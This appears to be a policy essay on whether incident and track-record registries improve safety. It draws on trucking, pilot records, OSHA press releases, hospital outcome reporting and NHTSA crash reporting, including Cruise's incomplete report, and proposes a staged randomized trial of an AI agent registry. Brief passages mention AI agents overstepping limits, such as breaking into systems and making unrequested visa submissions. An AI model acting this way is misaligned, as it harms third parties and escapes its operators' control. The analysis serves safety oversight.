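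The United States has had a stricter registry for truck drivers since January 2020. Employers must report drivers who fail or refuse a drug or alcohol test, and must check the registry before hiring a driver and once a year afterwards. A driver with an unresolved violation may not drive a truck. This ought to prevent some crashes, since it takes the driver off the road rather than only informing the next employer.

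The pandemic began within weeks of the registry's launch and changed how much Americans drove and how fast. Deaths in crashes involving large trucks rose sharply in 2021, but we can learn almost nothing about the registry's effect from that rise, nor could we have from a fall. A more useful study would use police crash records to compare trucking firms that lost many drivers to the new checks with similar firms that lost few.

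Airlines must now check a federal database of pilots' records. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had failed several flight tests, and the airline did not know about all of them when it hired him. Congress ordered the database in 2010, but the regulator did not issue the final rule until 2021. Meanwhile, in 2019, an Atlas Air cargo plane crashed in Texas, killing three people. Its first officer had concealed training failures at earlier airlines, and federal investigators listed the delay in delivering the database among the contributing factors.

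Atlas might have hired him anyway, as the Texas drug task force hired Tom Coleman. Still, two crashes in which an employer lacked part of a pilot's record make a reasonable case for sharing such records. Researchers probably can't test statistically whether sharing prevents crashes, because American passenger airlines can go for years without a fatal crash, with or without a database. They would do better to measure something more common, such as how often newly hired pilots fail their airline's training.

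### Publicising the worst offenders

The best-designed study of shared records concerns factories and building sites. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer and its violations, and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

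Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the penalty cutoff for press releases to imitate an experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to appear in a press release. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below it. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

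Johnson (2017), an earlier draft of the paper, reported that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces within five kilometres, a fall of 73%. Accidents also triggered fewer inspections at those workplaces, which suggests that serious injuries fell too. The inspectors' findings and the accident data didn't come from the press releases, so employers' reluctance to report can't fully explain the fall.

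The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from one press release. This is partly because an inspection reaches one workplace, while a release can reach every similar employer in the area. Slides on the research show effects up to 50 kilometres away (Johnson, 2022). The estimated number of inspections depends a good deal on the calculation, but even the 2017 draft put it at 40 or more.

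The improvement happened only where unions were strong, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association. Johnson attributes this to workers using the bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and to nearby employers wanting to avoid the same demands. Publicity alone may therefore not improve AI safety, because the people harmed by a careless agent often have no relationship with the company that runs it, and a retailer with one small contract has little power over its supplier. Large customers and insurers might have enough power, if they read the records.

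An AI registry could copy the cutoff, for instance by publicising every incident that cost more than $100,000. But companies would then have a reason to value their incidents just under the cutoff, so an independent body should estimate the costs.

Evidence from health care is less clear. Campanella and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of publishing hospitals' or doctors' results. Fourteen found an improvement, nine found no significant effect, three were mixed, and one, the study of heart report cards in New York and Pennsylvania described earlier, found harm.

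Ten of the studies had enough data on deaths to combine. Their combined risk ratio was 0.85, meaning that the risk of death was 15% lower with public reporting. At that ratio, a hospital's death rate of 5% would fall to 4.25%. The ratio was 0.85 in studies that compared the same hospitals before and after publication, and 0.91 in those that compared different hospitals over the same period. This difference could mean that some of the apparent benefit came from medicine improving everywhere, but it could also be due to chance.

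Even a 9% fall (0.91) would mean many lives saved, but that figure is an average of very different results. I², the estimated share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 99% for the ten studies, so a health minister can't count on a 9% or 15% fall from the next programme. Campanella and colleagues also rated the quality of the evidence as low because almost all the studies were observational.

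In one study, deaths after heart bypass surgery fell by 10.3% a year among older patients in New York, compared with 5.8% in the rest of the country. In another study, New York's patients were about half as likely to die after procedures to open blocked heart arteries as patients in Michigan, which did not require public reporting. That difference disappeared once researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

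Ontario's experience may be the most relevant to AI, because the province gave hospitals their bypass surgery results in confidence before publishing them. Deaths fell by 29% between the period with no reporting and the period of confidential reporting, and in-hospital deaths fell faster than elsewhere in Canada. Deaths did not fall further when the results became public. This doesn't prove that publicity adds nothing, because the hospitals may already have made the easy improvements by then. The fall under confidential reporting suggests that some organisations will act on a private comparison with their peers.

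Later work has not settled the question. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, described earlier findings as inconsistent, perhaps because the programmes differ so much. A 2026 review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, found modest but meaningful gains overall. *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* (2026), a study of stroke care, found that 95.2% of patients received every recommended treatment at hospitals that published their results, compared with 92.3% at other hospitals. Good hospitals are probably keener to publish, so publication may not have caused the difference.

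### Reporting crashes of automated vehicles

The closest thing to a working AI registry with mandatory reporting covers cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance. Automated driving systems are meant to do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 systems steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

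This trigger requires very little judgment, because a company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash and must report even if it hasn't verified the information or disagrees with it. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public files include the company, vehicle, month, road conditions and a description of what happened. They therefore work as both an incident registry and a track-record registry.

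NHTSA loosened the rules in June 2025.

| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day, update after ten | Report within five days |
| An airbag inflates | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | Five days, for automated driving only |
| Other crash in automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report only for some, such as those likely to cost over $1,000 |
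| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Nothing to report | Monthly statement saying so | No statement |

NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, its 2026 request to renew the order, gives the reasons. The one-day deadline required companies to keep staff available at weekends, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. NHTSA expects the 106 named companies to report about 5,425 crashes involving automated driving and 3,704 involving driver assistance each year. It estimates the total labour cost at $2.4 million, or roughly $250 a report, which is small for this industry.

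Most of these changes seem sensible, but dropping the monthly statement was probably a mistake. If a company files nothing in March, readers can no longer tell whether it had no crashes or forgot to report them. A one-line statement takes little effort, and the NPDB asks hospitals for a similar one every two years. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public files the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Engineers at other companies would need those details to learn from the crash.

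Even complete reports wouldn't show which vehicles are safer. A company whose cars send back detailed data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for its customers to call. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to say how many miles their vehicles drive.

### Turning crashes into rates

California collects mileage from companies that test automated vehicles on its roads, and Abraham and colleagues used it to calculate crashes per mile. But dividing by mileage doesn't correct for a change in the reporting rules. Suppose a company reports 100 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 90 crashes in 15 million miles the next. Its reported rate falls 40%, from 10 to 6 crashes per million miles. If another 30 crashes in the second year went unreported because they fell below a new $1,000 threshold, the comparable rate is 8, and the real improvement is 20%.

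A company has to drive about 270 million miles without a fatal crash before its record is good evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. American drivers have roughly 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would average three over that distance, with about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of having none. Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide useful evidence after far fewer miles.

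Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless taxis, and its researchers have combined this with crash-order reports to compare the taxis with human drivers. Such studies help people decide whether to trust the cars. They don't show whether the crash order made the cars safer, because a careful company might have built the same cars without it.

### What the crash reports led to

A 2026 recall shows how the reports can lead to action. Avride tests automated cars with a human operator on board. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May after Avride had reported 21 incidents in five months, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). The NHTSA notice opening the investigation lists only 16 separate incident reports, and the recall report doesn't explain the difference. The cars could veer or merge into the next lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there,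 and the operator might have too little time to react.

Avride reviewed the incidents and its records of near misses and operator takeovers. In August it recalled the software in 223 vehicles. But it had released the main fixes between January and March and finished installing them on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. In July it released another update, which warns the operator of a possible collision. The investigation may have prompted that update, although nothing in the recall document confirms this.

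The reports led to an investigation and a formal recall, but they can't be credited with the main repair. The public also gained an account of the fault, which another developer could use to test its own cars. To show that the account made roads safer, researchers would have to find developers that read it and fixed the same problem.

Records can also help show whether a repair worked. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars could pass stopped school buses. It had finished installing the corrected software on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after that date, and opened an inquiry into whether the correction worked. More driving and closer attention from schools could explain some of the later incidents. The incidents may not have been reported under the crash order, since driving past a bus isn't a crash. An AI registry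 could use the same check, so it should keep collecting incidents after a developer announces a fix.

### How Cruise left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

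Cruise filed its report the next day, as the order then required, but neither that report nor its ten-day update mentioned the dragging. The company first described it in a report on 3 November. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise had given the agency a video of the whole event before filing the first report. NHTSA could therefore see an omission that nobody could have detected from the report alone.

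In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan for better reporting. It also accepted at least two years of extra supervision, including regular reports on its mileage in each zip code, its software updates and its traffic violations. A review of its older reports found four more that needed extra detail, all of them describing low-speed crashes without severe injuries. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

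The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size, and it lost far more after the crash. California had already revoked its driverless licence, and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Fortune (2024) reported. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Because the crash and the incomplete reports happened together, nobody can say how much of this was punishment for leaving information out of the reports.

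Still, NHTSA imposed a penalty within a year, whereas the government had gone eighteen years without punishing a hospital for failing to report to the NPDB. NHTSA was able to act because it had video to check the company's account against. An AI registry would need similar evidence. If a developer reports that an agent "accessed an external website", an auditor should be able to check the log for whether the agent also submitted twenty visa applications.

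### Have AI incident databases changed what developers do?

Public AI incident databases are poorly suited to showing an effect on safety. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, drawn from 565 media reports between July 2014 and February 2025. No incidents appeared in 57% of the months, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. After comparing this record with the crash reports that California requires, they concluded that statistical models alone could not recover the true level of risk. They propose that experts judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or under control, using the models only as an aid.

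They do describe one case of influence. The database published a blog post saying that fraud with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian covered the post under a headline that called it a study. The example doesn't show whether any developer then made its product harder to misuse.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach is better evidence that shared records can change developers' behaviour, because other developers then searched their own systems and found similar incidents. But this was one very prominent disclosure, and it came from the company itself. Finding old incidents also makes people safer only if the developers fix the causes and their agents then break into fewer systems than they otherwise would have, and outsiders can't yet check whether either has happened.

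### A trial for an AI registry

A new incident registry could create a comparison group by admitting firms in stages. For example, if 120 firms that deploy AI agents wanted to join, the organisers could divide them at random into four groups of 30 and admit one group every six months.

| Months | Firms in the registry | Firms waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0 | 120 |
| 7–12 | 30 | 90 |
| 13–18 | 60 | 60 |
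| 19–24 | 90 | 30 |
| 25–30 | 120 | 0 |

Every firm in the experiment eventually gets access to the registry, which should make recruitment easier. Firms that volunteer may be more careful than most, so the result might not apply to those that don't. Urgent warnings should go to all 120 firms at once, since it would be wrong to withhold them for an experiment.

Outside auditors, who don't know which firms have joined the registry, visit every firm at the end of each period and check for 20 common faults. For example, they check whether an agent with a test login can reach live data, whether a person approves deletions, and whether the agent could erase the backups too. The auditors should vary the checks and keep the list secret so that firms can't prepare for them. They should also sample the agents' logs for incidents, whether or not the firm has reported any.

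The main outcome should be the number of faults, because serious incidents are too rare. If each firm has one every ten years on average, a group of 60 firms would have about three between months 13 and 18. Even if the registry halved the risk, the difference between the 60 firms in it and the 60 waiting to join would be too small to distinguish from chance. Faults are only a stand-in for harm, so the organisers should keep following the firms to see whether those with fewer faults go on to have fewer incidents.

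Suppose that the average firm starts with 6 faults out of 20, and that after allowing for each firm's first audit, the results have a standard deviation of 2.4. With 60 firms on each side, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is:

1.96 × 2.4 × √(1/60 + 1/60) ≈ 0.86 faults

A trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 1.2 faults (one fifth). The other audits would add some precision.

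The organisers should decide what counts as failure before the first firm joins. They might require the registry to remove at least one fault per firm to be worth its cost. If firms in the registry average 0.1 fewer faults than those waiting to join, the plausible range runs from 0.76 more to 0.96 fewer. The whole range falls short of one fault removed, so the registry has failed. If they average 0.7 fewer, the range runs from 0.16 more to 1.56 fewer, which includes one, so the trial needs more firms. A registry that fails this test should still count as a failure if the number of reports rises, because firms may be writing candid reports that nobody acts on.

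A developer that learns of a fault from the registry might also change its model for all its customers, including the firms that are waiting, which would make the registry look less useful than it is. The auditors should therefore record faults in the model separately from faults in how a firm uses it, and the organisers should judge the trial mainly on faults in use.

A track-record registry needs a different test, since it is supposed to change whom buyers hire. The organisers should run the trial in several separate regions or industries, give buyers access to the records in only some of them, and have auditors count the total losses from AI agents in each. Comparing a randomly chosen half of buyers who have access with the half who don't could exaggerate the benefit, because buyers with access will probably turn away some careless firms, which may then go to work for the other half. If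 buyers with access lose less but total losses are no lower than in the places without a registry, the registry has only moved the accidents to other customers, and that should count as failure too.
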